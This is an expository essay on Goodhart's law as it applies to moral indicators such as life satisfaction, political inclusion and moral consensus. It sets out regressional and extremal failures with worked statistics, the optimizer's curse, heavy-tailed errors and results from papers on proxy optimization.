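# Regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart failures in moral indicators

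## Moral indicators and the four ways a measure can fail

A moral indicator is a number that people use to judge whether a society or an institution is improving morally. Examples are average life satisfaction and the share of a minority that can vote. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that such a number tends to stop tracking what people care about once somebody tries hard to raise it. A standard classification divides these failures into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

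*Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines an indicator as a set of statistics that can serve as a proxy for phenomena nobody can measure directly. In this report, the goal, G, is what the user of the number wants more of, and the indicator or proxy, M, is the number itself. The discrepancy is M minus G. If the true average well-being in a town is 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a survey puts it at 7, the discrepancy is 0.5. The town has to rely on the survey because nobody can observe the true average.

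### Three moral indicators

Philosophers disagree about what moral progress is, so choosing a measure of it also means choosing a view of what it is. On the simplest account, which Dale Jamieson calls the "naïve conception", moral progress happens when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one, or when right acts become more common. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* points out, this works if there is a single fixed principle of right action or a stable set of virtues, but few people now believe that any one moral theory is enough to measure a society by. Some authors have given up on a definition and offer a criterion instead, such as Evans's (2017) "proxy property", which Albersmeier (2022) mentions in *The Concept of Moral Progress*. Three indicators, for welfare, inclusion and consensus, cover much of the range of views.

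The welfare indicator is mean life satisfaction, which a survey team measures by asking a sample of people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10 and averaging the answers. The goal is that people's lives go well. The indicator suits the view that the world gets morally better when people are better off. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, holds that the moral truth consists in maximizing overall well-being while giving everyone's interests equal consideration, and an average that counts each respondent once fits that idea fairly well. But Albersmeier raises a difficulty for the view behind the indicator. On this naïve conception, a rainstorm that ends a drought would count as moral progress because it makes the world better, even though nobody had acted any better. Mean life satisfaction has the same weakness, since it would presumably rise after the rain.

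The inclusion indicator is the share of a group's members who hold full rights. When the concern is power more than legal standing, people use the group's share of seats instead, such as the percentage of parliamentary seats held by women. The goal is that the group's interests count for as much as everyone else's. The indicator rests on the view that moral progress consists in taking the interests of more and more beings into account, an idea that gave Singer's 1981 book *The Expanding Circle* its title. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people can become more inclusive when social and economic conditions are favourable, and they see the best evidence of this in the extension of human rights to all human beings and of moral consideration to animals. Albersmeier reports that writers on the subject widely treat growing inclusivity as a hallmark of moral progress, but adds that more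 inclusion is an improvement only if the existing morality excludes too many, a condition these writers usually take for granted. A society could in principle extend moral consideration to too many kinds of thing, in which case the indicator would rise as the society's morality got worse.

The consensus indicator is the percentage of people who give the same answer to a moral question, such as whether factory farming is wrong. Agreement may be worth little in itself, since frightened people can agree about a great deal, but two views give reasons to measure it. Philip Kitcher, a pragmatist, treats morality as a way of solving the problems of living together. He considers a solution justified if everyone it affects would endorse it in an ideal conversation, with full information and mutual sympathy. Agreement in a survey is then a rough proxy for agreement in that conversation. Michael Huemer,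 a moral realist, infers that liberal values are true from the decline of torture, slavery, war and colonialism over recent centuries, because he thinks their truth would best explain such a coherent shift. Anyone who accepts this inference can take growing agreement on those values as a sign that people are getting nearer to the truth.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives a reason for caution about this third number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, she argues that unaccountable power causes moral blindness, which better arguments are rarely enough to cure. Social movements such as British abolitionism had to unsettle existing norms before genuine collective reflection could start. Measured agreement would probably fall while a movement was doing this.

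The three indicators need not change together, and none covers everything people mean by moral progress. Buchanan and Powell list nine types of moral progress, including better moral concepts, better motivation and better compliance with valid norms. The treatment of animals shows that one type can improve without another. Many people in Western societies now accept that animals matter morally and find factory farming hard to justify, but most still eat its products. A poll on whether factory farming is wrong might therefore show steady improvement for decades while the farms produced as much as before.

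### From a footnote on money to a general law

Goodhart's law began as a joke about central banking. In 1970 Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, helped to estimate how much money people in Britain would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relation looked quite stable, and the Bank preferred a broad measure of money, £M3, as its main gauge of monetary conditions. It also used the work as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank lending in 1971. The relation soon broke down. In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, while the relation for a narrower measure, M1, held up. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls a similar pattern in most developed countries, where the relation for the central bank's chosen measure almost always failed worst.

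That last detail matters most because an oil shock and a property boom might have upset all such relations in those years, but they don't obviously explain why the chosen one suffered most. Goodhart attributed much of the British failure to the change of rules, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering higher interest. Rates rose so far that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Critics blamed lax monetary policy.

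At a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference, Goodhart turned the observation into a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart reprinted the paper in 1984 as *Problems of Monetary Management*. In the first-person entry *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on some limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis.

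The American social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), whose *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* contains the standard classification, note that he arguably got there first. According to Campbell's law, the more people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more tempted they are to falsify it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt" the activities it was set up to track. One of Campbell's examples is the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that a police force solves. Officers under pressure to raise the rate can delay recording a complaint until they have solved the crime, which makes the rate misleading. They can also corrupt the administration of justice by helping a burglar get a lighter sentence in return for confessions to other unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglar probably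 never committed.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the later, better-known wording from Goodhart through Keith Hoskin, who extended the point to all kinds of measures in 1996, to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, Strathern wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was examination results. Once everyone expects students to get a good grade, the grade is less useful to examiners for identifying the good students.

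The law has grown broader with each retelling. Goodhart said only that statistical relations tend to break down under pressure for control. Strathern's sentence omits "tend to". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, quotes her sentence but opens with a broader definition, that measuring something changes people's behaviour. A ministry could not work out from any of these versions how its own indicator might fail, or how soon.

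### States, goals and thresholds

Manheim and Garrabrant aim to separate the mechanisms. Their paper expands an earlier list by Garrabrant and is meant for public policy and economic regulation as well as machine learning. They start from a system and the set S of its possible states. A state, s, can be anything the user of an indicator might choose, such as a town, a policy, or a country in a given year. G(s) is how much of the goal the state contains, and M(s) is its score on the indicator. The person or institution making the choice, called the regulator, would like to use G(s) but does not fully know it, and so uses M(s).

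In the simplest version of the model the regulator does one thing only, which is to pick a threshold c and accept every state for which

M(s) ≥ c.

Suppose a foundation wants to find out what good lives have in common and has satisfaction scores for 200 towns. It might keep 60 towns (30 percent) if the threshold c is 7, and six (3 percent) if c is 8. Optimization pressure is how hard someone pushes the indicator, and in this model it increases as the fraction of towns that pass the threshold shrinks. The foundation cares about the average welfare of the towns it keeps, written E[G | M ≥ c] in probability theory. Goodhart's law concerns how that average compares with the scores as c rises. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimization causes the statistical relationship between the goal and the indicator to collapse.

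The model assumes one indicator with a hard cut-off, but regulators often use several indicators at once, or favour high scores without a hard cut-off. Manheim and Garrabrant expect similar dynamics in those cases. A larger simplification is that the model gives every state one true value of G, and the regulator's only problem is not knowing it. This seems harmless when the goal is to predict wind damage, one of the paper's examples, but less clearly so when the goal is welfare.

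### Selection and intervention

The foundation in the example uses selection, which means choosing among existing options by their score without changing them. The six towns that scored 8 or more had those scores before anyone set the cutoff, and a different cutoff would leave every town as it is. A ministry that wants more towns to reach 8 needs intervention, which means acting on the world so that the score changes. It could reduce unemployment or open clinics, or it could move the survey to a holiday weekend in the hope that people will answer more cheerfully. Likewise, an aid agency selects if it picks partner countries by the share of parliamentary seats that women hold, and a parliament intervenes if it reserves seats for women.

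The same data can justify selecting towns by their scores without justifying an intervention to raise those scores. Suppose people in high-scoring towns mostly have good lives. That correlation is enough for the foundation, at least among ordinary towns, because the high scorers it picks will mostly be places where people live well. The ministry also needs to know where the correlation comes from. If it arose because good lives lead people to give high answers, a ministry that obtains high answers some other way has no reason to expect good lives as well. Garrabrant's test for this kind of problem is whether it would go away if the regulator had found a state with the high score instead of producing one.

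In practice, a regulator that only selects may still cause others to intervene. If the foundation announces that it will give money to every town that scores above 8, the mayors have a reason to raise their scores and will intervene to do so.

### The four failures

Garrabrant illustrates the four failures with basketball, where height is usually the indicator and playing ability the goal.

- Regressional failure: whoever selects on an imperfect indicator selects for the discrepancy as well as for the goal, so the states with the highest M have, on average, less G than their scores suggest. Height helps in basketball, but a random person of seven feet would probably play worse than the best player, whose height Garrabrant gives as six foot three.
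- Extremal failure: extreme values of M can belong to states in which the relation between M and G differs from the one that people observed in ordinary cases. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal failure: the regulator intervenes to raise M, and the intervention changes the relation between M and G, so that M can rise without G. Here Garrabrant swaps the roles. Someone who wants to be taller notices that good players are tall, and takes up basketball.
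- Adversarial failure: an agent with different goals, such as another person or organisation, responds to the regulator's use of M, and the response breaks the link between M and G. Aspiring professional players might lie about their height.

Regressional and extremal failure can arise from selection alone, while causal failure requires the regulator to intervene. Adversarial failure requires a second party, who may work through any of the other three mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant say the failures often occur together. They also say their categories do not match what earlier authors were discussing, because nobody had laid out the earlier terms formally. They place Campbell's law closest to one form of adversarial failure, and Garrabrant takes adversarial failure to be the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law too. Strathern's sentence is worded loosely enough to fit all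 four types of failure.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* says the classification separates the cases but does not fully formalise the problem. That seems right. The definitions are enough to identify which mechanism is at work, but a regulator could not use them alone to calculate how much of the goal will be lost at a given threshold.

One remaining question about moral indicators is which of the four failures grow as the regulator optimizes the indicator harder, and which grow in a new situation, meaning a case unlike those in which anyone has checked the indicator against the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the importance of these failures depends on how much power goes into optimizing the indicator, so they regard the subject as especially critical for artificial intelligence. But a regulator can optimize harder in a familiar situation, as when a ministry raises its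 threshold from 7 to 9 for the same towns it has always surveyed. It can also face a new situation while optimizing only weakly, as when the ministry applies a lenient threshold to a population nobody has surveyed.

The other question is which failures depend on the goal being a contested concept, one whose correct application competent people dispute. Welfare, for example, is pleasure on one conception and satisfaction with one's life on another. The same town may have a different value of G on each conception, and more survey data will not by itself show which conception is right. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the indicator had failed.

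## Regressional failure: selecting for error along with the goal

Regressional failure can occur whenever someone selects by an imperfect indicator. Suppose a foundation wants to fund the welfare programme that does people the most good, and has survey scores for 100 programmes. Each score reflects both what the programme achieved and some error, such as from a sample that happened to include many cheerful people. The programme with the highest score is probably a good one, but its error is probably positive too, since a programme with a large negative error would seldom come first. The foundation should therefore expect the winner to do less good than its score suggests, even if the survey is right on average and nobody has tried to influence it.

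Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional failure the most fundamental Goodhart effect, because a regulator cannot avoid it by switching indicators unless the new one measures the goal exactly. It is also the easiest of the four failures to quantify.

### How much of a high score is real

The model is M = G + discrepancy. Assume that G and the discrepancy are independent and that both follow a normal curve with a mean of zero, so that G = 0 for the average programme. The best prediction of G from M is then a straight line whose slope is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Because M is just G plus something unrelated to G, that covariance equals the variance of G, and so

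E[G | M = m] = (Var(G) / Var(M)) × m.

Var(G) measures how widely the programmes differ in the good they do, and Var(M) is Var(G) plus the variance of the error. If Var(G) is 1 and the error variance is 0.25, Var(M) is 1.25 and the factor is 1/1.25, or 0.8. On average, four fifths of a programme's measured lead over the others is real, and the rest is error.

The highest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal curve is about 2.51 on average. The scores here have a standard deviation of 1.12, so the highest-scoring of 100 programmes scores about 2.80 on average. It delivers 0.8 times that, or 2.24. The same calculation works for any number of programmes.

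| Programmes compared | Score of the winner | Welfare it delivers | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 | 3.45 | 0.86 |

The overestimate grows as the foundation becomes more selective, but so does the welfare it gets. If it only needs to choose a programme to fund, it should still take the top scorer, and it gains by looking at more programmes. With a perfect indicator it would have found a programme worth 2.51 among the 100, so the survey errors reduced the welfare it got by 0.27.

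Selection also makes the score less useful for telling the selected programmes apart. The correlation between score and welfare is 0.89 across all programmes, about 0.53 among the top 1 percent by score, and about 0.41 among the top 0.01 percent. It falls because the selected programmes have similar scores, and luck accounts for more of the differences between them.

If the foundation surveys the winner again with a fresh sample, it should expect a score of about 2.24, even though the programme has not changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It also happens at the bottom of the table, where the worst of the 100 programmes will on average appear to improve from -2.80 to -2.24. A ministry that sends inspectors to its lowest-scoring towns will usually see their scores rise the following year, whether or not the inspectors helped.

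### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a term that seems to come from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). The paper describes someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if the person repeated the analysis many times, but the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average.

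Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that does not assume a normal distribution. Suppose a person chooses option A, while option B is truly the best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, or the person would have chosen B. A's true value is at most B's. So A's overestimate is at least as large as B's. Because the estimates are unbiased, B's overestimate is zero on average, so A's is zero or more on average.

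In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, three options have the same true value and their estimates have independent normal errors. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed by 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With ten options the figure is 1.54, and with 30 it is around 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The expected disappointment is largest when the options are equally good, which is when the choice matters least, and it shrinks as their true values move apart. If the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54 and the person picks the best option 73 percent of the time. If they lie three apart, it is 0.07 and the person picks the best option 98 percent of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's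 Curse"* (2007), which fixed a simulation error that had made the curse look milder. The original paper gave 0.22 in place of 0.54.

Errors that all the options share do less damage. Smith and Winkler imagine a choice between two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the chooser will then pick an overestimated option. If the errors always go the same way, that chance falls to 50 percent and the average overestimate is zero. A foundation that surveys every programme in the same week with the same questions should therefore be less prone to the curse than one that relies on each programme's own survey.

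*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, stresses that the curse lies in the inflated estimate and that the decision itself need not be bad. This is true if all the scores are equally reliable, but if they are not, picking the top score can be a mistake. Suppose programme X scores 2.0 in a large trial with an error variance of 0.25, and programme Y scores 2.8 in a small pilot with an error variance of 1. The factor is 0.8 for X and 0.5 for Y, so the foundation should expect 1.6 from X and only 1.4 from Y.

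Smith and Winkler propose discounting the estimates in this way before choosing. The analyst states in advance how widely the true values probably vary and how accurate the estimates are, combines the two by Bayes' rule, and ranks the options by the result. Under these assumptions the curse goes away. Ben-Haim questions where the analyst would get the probabilities in practice. Nobody observes the true welfare effects of past programmes, so a foundation can only guess at Var(G), and the factor of 0.8 is no better than that guess.

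### When very large errors are common

The mild results so far depend on errors following a normal distribution, which makes very large errors extremely rare. With other error distributions, selection can be useless or even harmful. A useful test is how much more likely a good option is than a bad one to pass the threshold, and how this advantage changes as the threshold rises.

Suppose a good option has G = 0.9 and a bad one has G = 0.1. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, the good option is about 190 times as likely as the bad one to score above 2 and about 4,000 times as likely to score above 3, and its advantage keeps growing as the threshold rises. If the errors are instead exponential with a mean of 0.4, they are always positive and their frequency falls by the same proportion with each further step. The good option is then 7.4 times as likely to pass any threshold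 from 1 upwards, so raising the threshold no longer helps. If the errors follow a power law, the chance of an error larger than x falls only as a power of x, here 1/x³. The good option is then 2.6 times as likely as the bad one to score above 3, but only 1.08 times as likely to score above 30. With such errors, almost every option that passes a very high threshold has an enormous error, and being good barely changes an option's chance of passing.

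El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results of this kind for a discrepancy that is independent of the goal. They study how the correlation between goal and measure among the accepted options changes as the regulator accepts fewer of them. When the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation approaches zero extremely slowly. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy is exponential, the correlation reaches zero at a definite point, after which the average goal stops rising. In the example with an average error of 0.4, the regulator reaches that point when it accepts about 37 percent of the options, and the average goal stays at about 0.69, compared with 0.5 for a random choice.

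With the same goal and a power-law discrepancy, the correlation between score and goal becomes negative among the options that pass the threshold. As selection gets stricter, the average goal rises at first, then falls sharply to where it would have been with no selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain the negative correlation by a property of power laws, which is that options needing a larger error to reach the threshold overshoot it by more on average. If the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³ and the threshold is 3, a good option with G = 0.9 that passes scores 4.05 on average. A bad one with G = 0.1 scores 4.45, because it needed a larger error to pass.

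If the goal follows a power law too, the result depends on which has the heavier tail. When very large values of the goal are more common than very large errors, the correlation among top scorers approaches 1 and the measure is excellent. When large errors are more common, the correlation turns negative, though this may happen only under very strict selection. In one numerical example, it turned negative only when the regulator accepted about one option in four million.

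El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude from these results, as a rule of thumb, that it can be counterproductive to accept a smaller fraction of options than √(1/ρ² - 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal. If the correlation is 0.9, the regulator should accept no fewer than the top 49 percent, and if it is 0.99, no fewer than the top 14 percent. Safely picking the top 1 percent would take a correlation of 0.99995, which few social indicators can approach.

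The rule is a warning about discrepancies with heavy tails. It is far too strict when errors are normal, and taken literally it would prohibit most uses of rankings. The foundation in the worked example had a correlation of 0.89 and did best by taking the top programme out of 10,000. A regulator therefore needs to know both the correlation and how common very large errors are. Ordinary data provide little evidence about the latter because very large errors are rare in samples of modest size.

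Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) reach similar conclusions under more general conditions in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They study language models trained on a learned reward score, but two of their theorems concern plain selection above a threshold. Both theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the average goal among accepted options falls back to the average of all options as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough, as with a normal curve, and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal among accepted options rises without limit.

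### Errors that depend on the goal

The theorems described so far assume that the size of the error does not depend on how good the option is. Surveys can easily violate this assumption. Participants in an excellent programme may exaggerate out of gratitude, and people in a badly run town may be afraid to complain.

Adrien Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When goal and discrepancy are jointly normal, they find that dependence changes the numbers but not the general picture. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy and c the covariance between the two. If a is larger than b, the average goal among options scoring above a high threshold m is roughly

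(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m.

With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, this gives the factor of 0.8 again. If grateful participants raise c to 0.2, the factor falls to 0.73, so a given score means less. But the top scorer of 100 programmes now scores about 3.22 and delivers about 2.34, slightly more than the 2.24 delivered before, because this exaggeration pushes good programmes up the ranking. If participants in the best programmes tend to understate their satisfaction, so that c is -0.2, the top scorer scores 2.31 and delivers 2.18, which makes the overestimate much smaller but the choice slightly worse. When c is below -0.25, the factor is greater than 1 and the top scorer delivers more than its score.

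Dependence can do far more harm when the error has a heavy tail. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, very large errors occur mainly where the goal is close to zero, its lowest possible value. Selecting for a high score then mostly selects such cases, and the average goal falls to zero as the threshold rises. In their example it falls faster when the tail is lighter, contrary to what one would expect, because an enormous error is then even stronger evidence of a goal near zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a still worse example, in which the average goal falls without limit even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. For this to happen, it is enough that the tail of the error is heaviest where the goal is worst.

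Light-tailed errors are not complete protection either. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where the goal is normally distributed and the proxy measures it perfectly for unusually good and unusually bad options, but with normal errors of standard deviation 2 for the ordinary options in between. The errors average zero across the whole range. But nearly all the very highest scores belong to ordinary options with large errors, so raising the threshold eventually stops helping. A foundation could face this problem if it measured famous programmes carefully and all the others with small, noisy surveys.

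The two papers that El-Mhamdi co-wrote define "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law strong when goal and measure are negatively correlated among the top scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* formally defines it as strong only when the average goal falls to its lowest possible value. A goal between 0 and 1 with an independent power-law discrepancy is therefore a strong case in the first paper but a weak one in the second, because the average goal falls back to 0.5, not 0. Kwa and colleagues call the same outcome catastrophic. The later paper calls the normal-distribution case "benign" because the correlation disappears while the goal keeps rising. Anyone who reads that an indicator is subject to a strong Goodhart's law should check which definition the writer is using.

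### Can a moral indicator have very large errors?

The error in average life satisfaction does not seem to be heavy-tailed, as long as true well-being lies on the same scale of 0 to 10 as the answers. No score can then be wrong by more than 10 points, and a bounded quantity cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded quantity can still behave like a heavy-tailed one in practice if the bounds are wide enough, but on this scale they are narrow. If most towns average about 7, no town can be more than 3 points above them.

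Averaging also helps, because the error from interviewing a sample instead of everyone is close to normal when the sample is large. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 2, the average has a standard error of 0.06 with 1,000 answers and 0.4 with 25. Villages with small samples will therefore be over-represented at both the top and bottom of a national ranking. A ministry can correct for this by discounting small samples more heavily, as in the comparison between X and Y.

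The scale has a different problem near 10, where scores cluster at the maximum. Someone who already answers 10 cannot report improvement, so the indicator understates further gains and stops distinguishing between very good lives. Manheim and Garrabrant classify measurement beyond an instrument's limits as extremal failure, as when a gauge reads too low in extreme winds.

The reassuring answer depends on well-being being bounded in the same way as the survey. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, in a passage they call somewhat speculative, that a measure without long tails can still have a discrepancy with a long tail if the goal has one. On some moral views the goal does have one, because the worst suffering is far worse than the best lives are good. In a town of 1,000 people, 990 might be at 8 while ten are in agony that deserves a value of -500. The ten can only answer 0, so the survey average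 is 7.92, while the true average on this view is 2.92. A foundation that selected towns by their survey average would not notice the difference. The discrepancy also depends on the goal, so the theorems for independent errors do not apply.

Totals are more exposed to regressional failure than averages. An aid organisation may rank programmes by the number of people reached times the average gain per person, and the number reached varies enormously. An error of 0.1 points per person adds up to 100 points for a programme with 1,000 participants and to a million points for one with 10 million. If programme sizes have a heavy tail, the errors in the totals will tend to have one too.

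But the true totals also grow with the number of people, and an indicator can work very well when the goal has a heavier tail than the error. The danger is probably greatest when the number of beneficiaries, or their capacity to benefit, is a guess. For example, an estimate of how much a pesticide rule helps insects could be wrong by many powers of ten in either direction. A programme with such an uncertain estimate could easily rank first in total benefits because of its error.

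The organisation could cap the totals to keep any one error from dominating. Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding a score can cause problems when large values are real. A trading program with a cap on its recorded profits would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. Similarly, an aid organisation that capped benefits at a million points would have no reason to prefer a programme worth a billion to one worth a million.

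### Inclusion and consensus

A parliament can count its women members almost without error, but the count still differs from the goal, which is that women's interests matter as much as men's. The gap is large wherever women hold seats but party leaders make the decisions. Suppose the correlation across countries between women's share of seats and the weight given to women's interests is 0.6, and the normal model is roughly right. A country two standard deviations above average in seats should then be only 1.2 standard deviations above average in the weight given to women's interests. Even with a bigger sample, an aid agency that picks the countries with the highest shares will get better partners than it would at random, but also disproportionately many countries where those seats carry little influence.

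Polls on moral questions have little sampling error. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points when opinion is evenly split and 0.7 points when 95 percent agree. On Kitcher's view, the number that matters is how many people would agree after an ideal conversation, and the poll may differ from that number by far more than the sampling error. People also agree because the question is worded so that only one answer sounds decent, or because dissent is risky. Suppose an ethics council goes through 200 polled questions and declares the ten with the most agreement settled. This procedure favors questions where people have good reasons to agree, but it also favors leading questions and questions where people are afraid to disagree.

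Part of the discrepancy in all three indicators may come from disagreement about the goal. If so, the discrepancy differs for each conception of welfare, inclusion or justified agreement.

### Is this what Goodhart meant?

One can object that this is ordinary statistics and has little to do with Goodhart's law, because Goodhart wrote about a regularity that collapses under pressure for control. In the normal model, the relation between score and value stays the same under selection. A programme with a score of 2.80 is worth 2.24 on average both before and after the foundation starts selecting, so the only mistake is to read the score as if it had no error.

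The history supports this objection, and Goodhart's own later work also addresses a different problem. In *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model a statistician who fits a prediction rule to clean data. The people the rule applies to then manipulate their characteristics at a known cost. The bias they name after Goodhart comes from this manipulation and would not arise if the people stayed passive, as the foundation's programmes do.

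Mateusz makes a similar point about definitions in a rival classification, *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*. There, a Goodhart failure occurs only if the result disappoints and the person then sees that they should have acted differently. Random noise added to the outcome is relatively mild on this account, because it doesn't change the best action. By that standard, the foundation that picked the best of 100 programmes did not fail, because it had made the right choice even though the result was disappointing.

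The objection is fair about the history, and it also holds for ranking options whose scores are equally reliable. But people also use moral indicators to decide whether something is worth doing at all. Suppose the best programme is worth its cost only if its benefit is at least 2.5. A foundation that believes the score of 2.80 will fund it and lose by doing so. The choice between options can also be wrong when some scores are noisier than others or when the errors have heavy tails, and Mateusz's definition would presumably count that as a failure.

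Calculating the regressional effect first is also useful because it shows how much disappointment to expect when nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose the foundation funds the winner, surveys it again and gets a score of 2.2. It may suspect that the staff coached the first set of respondents, but the normal model predicts a drop of that size even when the staff are honest. On the same assumptions, a second score below 1 would happen by chance only about three times in a hundred, so the foundation would then have good reason to look for one of the other three failures.

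## Extremal failure: relationships that break at high scores

In the normal model of regressional failure, the foundation could safely pick the programme with the highest score, even though that score was too high. With extremal failure this is no longer safe, because beyond some point a higher score can go with less of the goal. Women's share of parliamentary seats is an example. Women hold fewer than half the seats in most parliaments, and among these a higher share probably means that women's interests come closer to counting as much as men's. A parliament that was 95 percent women would probably be further from equal consideration than an evenly split one, but an aid agency that ranked countries by this indicator would put its country first.

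Manheim and Garrabrant compare extremal failure to out-of-sample prediction, which means applying a relationship to cases outside the range where it was observed. A regulator who chooses by score tends to reach such cases, because extreme scores are rare in the original data.

### A limit on what is possible

Garrabrant uses a mathematical example to separate extremal from regressional failure. The goal G and the indicator M are correlated and both follow a normal curve, but no option can lie outside a large circle around the average. For example, if both are measured in standard deviations from the average, the correlation could be 0.8 and the circle's radius 4, so that M² + G² can never exceed 16.

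| Score M | Average G with no circle | Average G inside the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| 3.5 | 2.80 | 1.67 |
| 3.8 | 3.04 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 0 |

Without the circle, only regressional failure occurs, and the average goal keeps rising as the score increases. Inside the circle, the average goal peaks just below a score of 3 and then falls. An option with the highest possible score of 4 must have G = 0, the same as an average option. Garrabrant explains that the correlation no longer matters at that point, and the limit on what is possible determines which option wins.

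A data set of ordinary size would not reveal the problem. Only about one option in 2,000 scores above 3 and one in 200,000 above 3.5, so a survey of 200 towns would show only a healthy correlation of 0.8. Searching more options also helps for a long time. The best of 2,000 typically scores about 3 and delivers about 2. A search would have to cover some 80 million options to find a winner with a score near 3.8, and that winner would deliver only about half as much.

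### Too simple a formula, or a different process

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failure into two subtypes. They call one "model insufficiency". The regulator relies on a formula that is roughly right for ordinary cases but leaves something out, and what it leaves out becomes important at high scores. Suppose that the true relation between welfare and score is

G = M - 0.05 × M³,

and that the ministry has only studied towns with scores between -1 and 1. The second term never exceeds 0.05 in those towns, so ordinary survey error would hide it, and the ministry would reasonably conclude that G = M. At a score of 3 the real figure is 1.65, at 4 it is 0.8, and at 5 it is -1.25, which is worse than any town in the original data. The regulator may also know about the extra term and drop it to keep the measure simple, without considering that selection will lead to cases where it matters.

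The other subtype is a change of regime, in which a different process produces the scores beyond some point, so even a perfect formula for ordinary cases would fail there. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest version, G is M plus one constant up to a threshold and M plus another constant above it. Their example is the relation between wind speed and height, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Even years of measurements near the ground could therefore lead to wrong predictions for higher altitudes.

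The two are not sharply distinct, since one can always write a change of regime as a single, more complicated formula. In practice, they differ in whether ordinary cases contain any trace of the break. If they do, a larger or more careful survey could find the missing term. But if a different process takes over past a threshold, only observations from beyond that threshold will help, and a regulator may not have any.

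### Values that the indicator leaves out

Moral indicators are especially likely to rest on too simple a formula, because people value many things and a survey measures few of them. Mean life satisfaction, for example, does not directly measure autonomy, the control people have over their own lives. Among ordinary towns, this omission may do little harm, because people with more autonomy are often more satisfied. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove what happens when someone maximizes such an incomplete measure.

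The model concerns a person who gives a robot an incomplete objective, but the mathematics doesn't require the optimizer to be a robot. The model describes a state of the world as a list of features, such as satisfaction and autonomy. People want more of each feature, and each has a lowest possible level. Every feature also uses up some of a limited budget, so they can't all be at their maximum. The indicator counts only some of the features and increases with each of those. According to the theorem, if optimization settles on a state where the indicator is as high as the budget allows, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible level.

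To prove this, suppose the optimizer has settled on a state where autonomy is above its minimum. It could reduce autonomy a little and use the freed budget to raise satisfaction. Because the indicator ignores autonomy, the score would go up. The original state therefore did not have the highest possible score, and the optimizer would not have settled there. The same argument works however many features the indicator includes, as long as it omits one. If a ministry adds health, income and friendship to its index, it protects those three, but optimizing the index still pushes autonomy to its minimum.

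Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this failure can occur even when the indicator measures no part of the goal. Suppose a ministry cares only about welfare but counts clinics, because people in places with more clinics have so far had better lives. If clinics compete for money with other things that improve lives, welfare is itself an omitted feature, and maximizing clinics would drive it to its minimum. Neth takes this as one explanation of why correlations disappear under optimization.

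The failure Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe is not causal by Garrabrant's test. Their optimizer intervenes in the world, but the same failure occurs when someone finds the high-scoring state instead of producing it. If every feasible combination of satisfaction and autonomy already existed in some town, a foundation that merely picked the most satisfied town would pick one with no autonomy.

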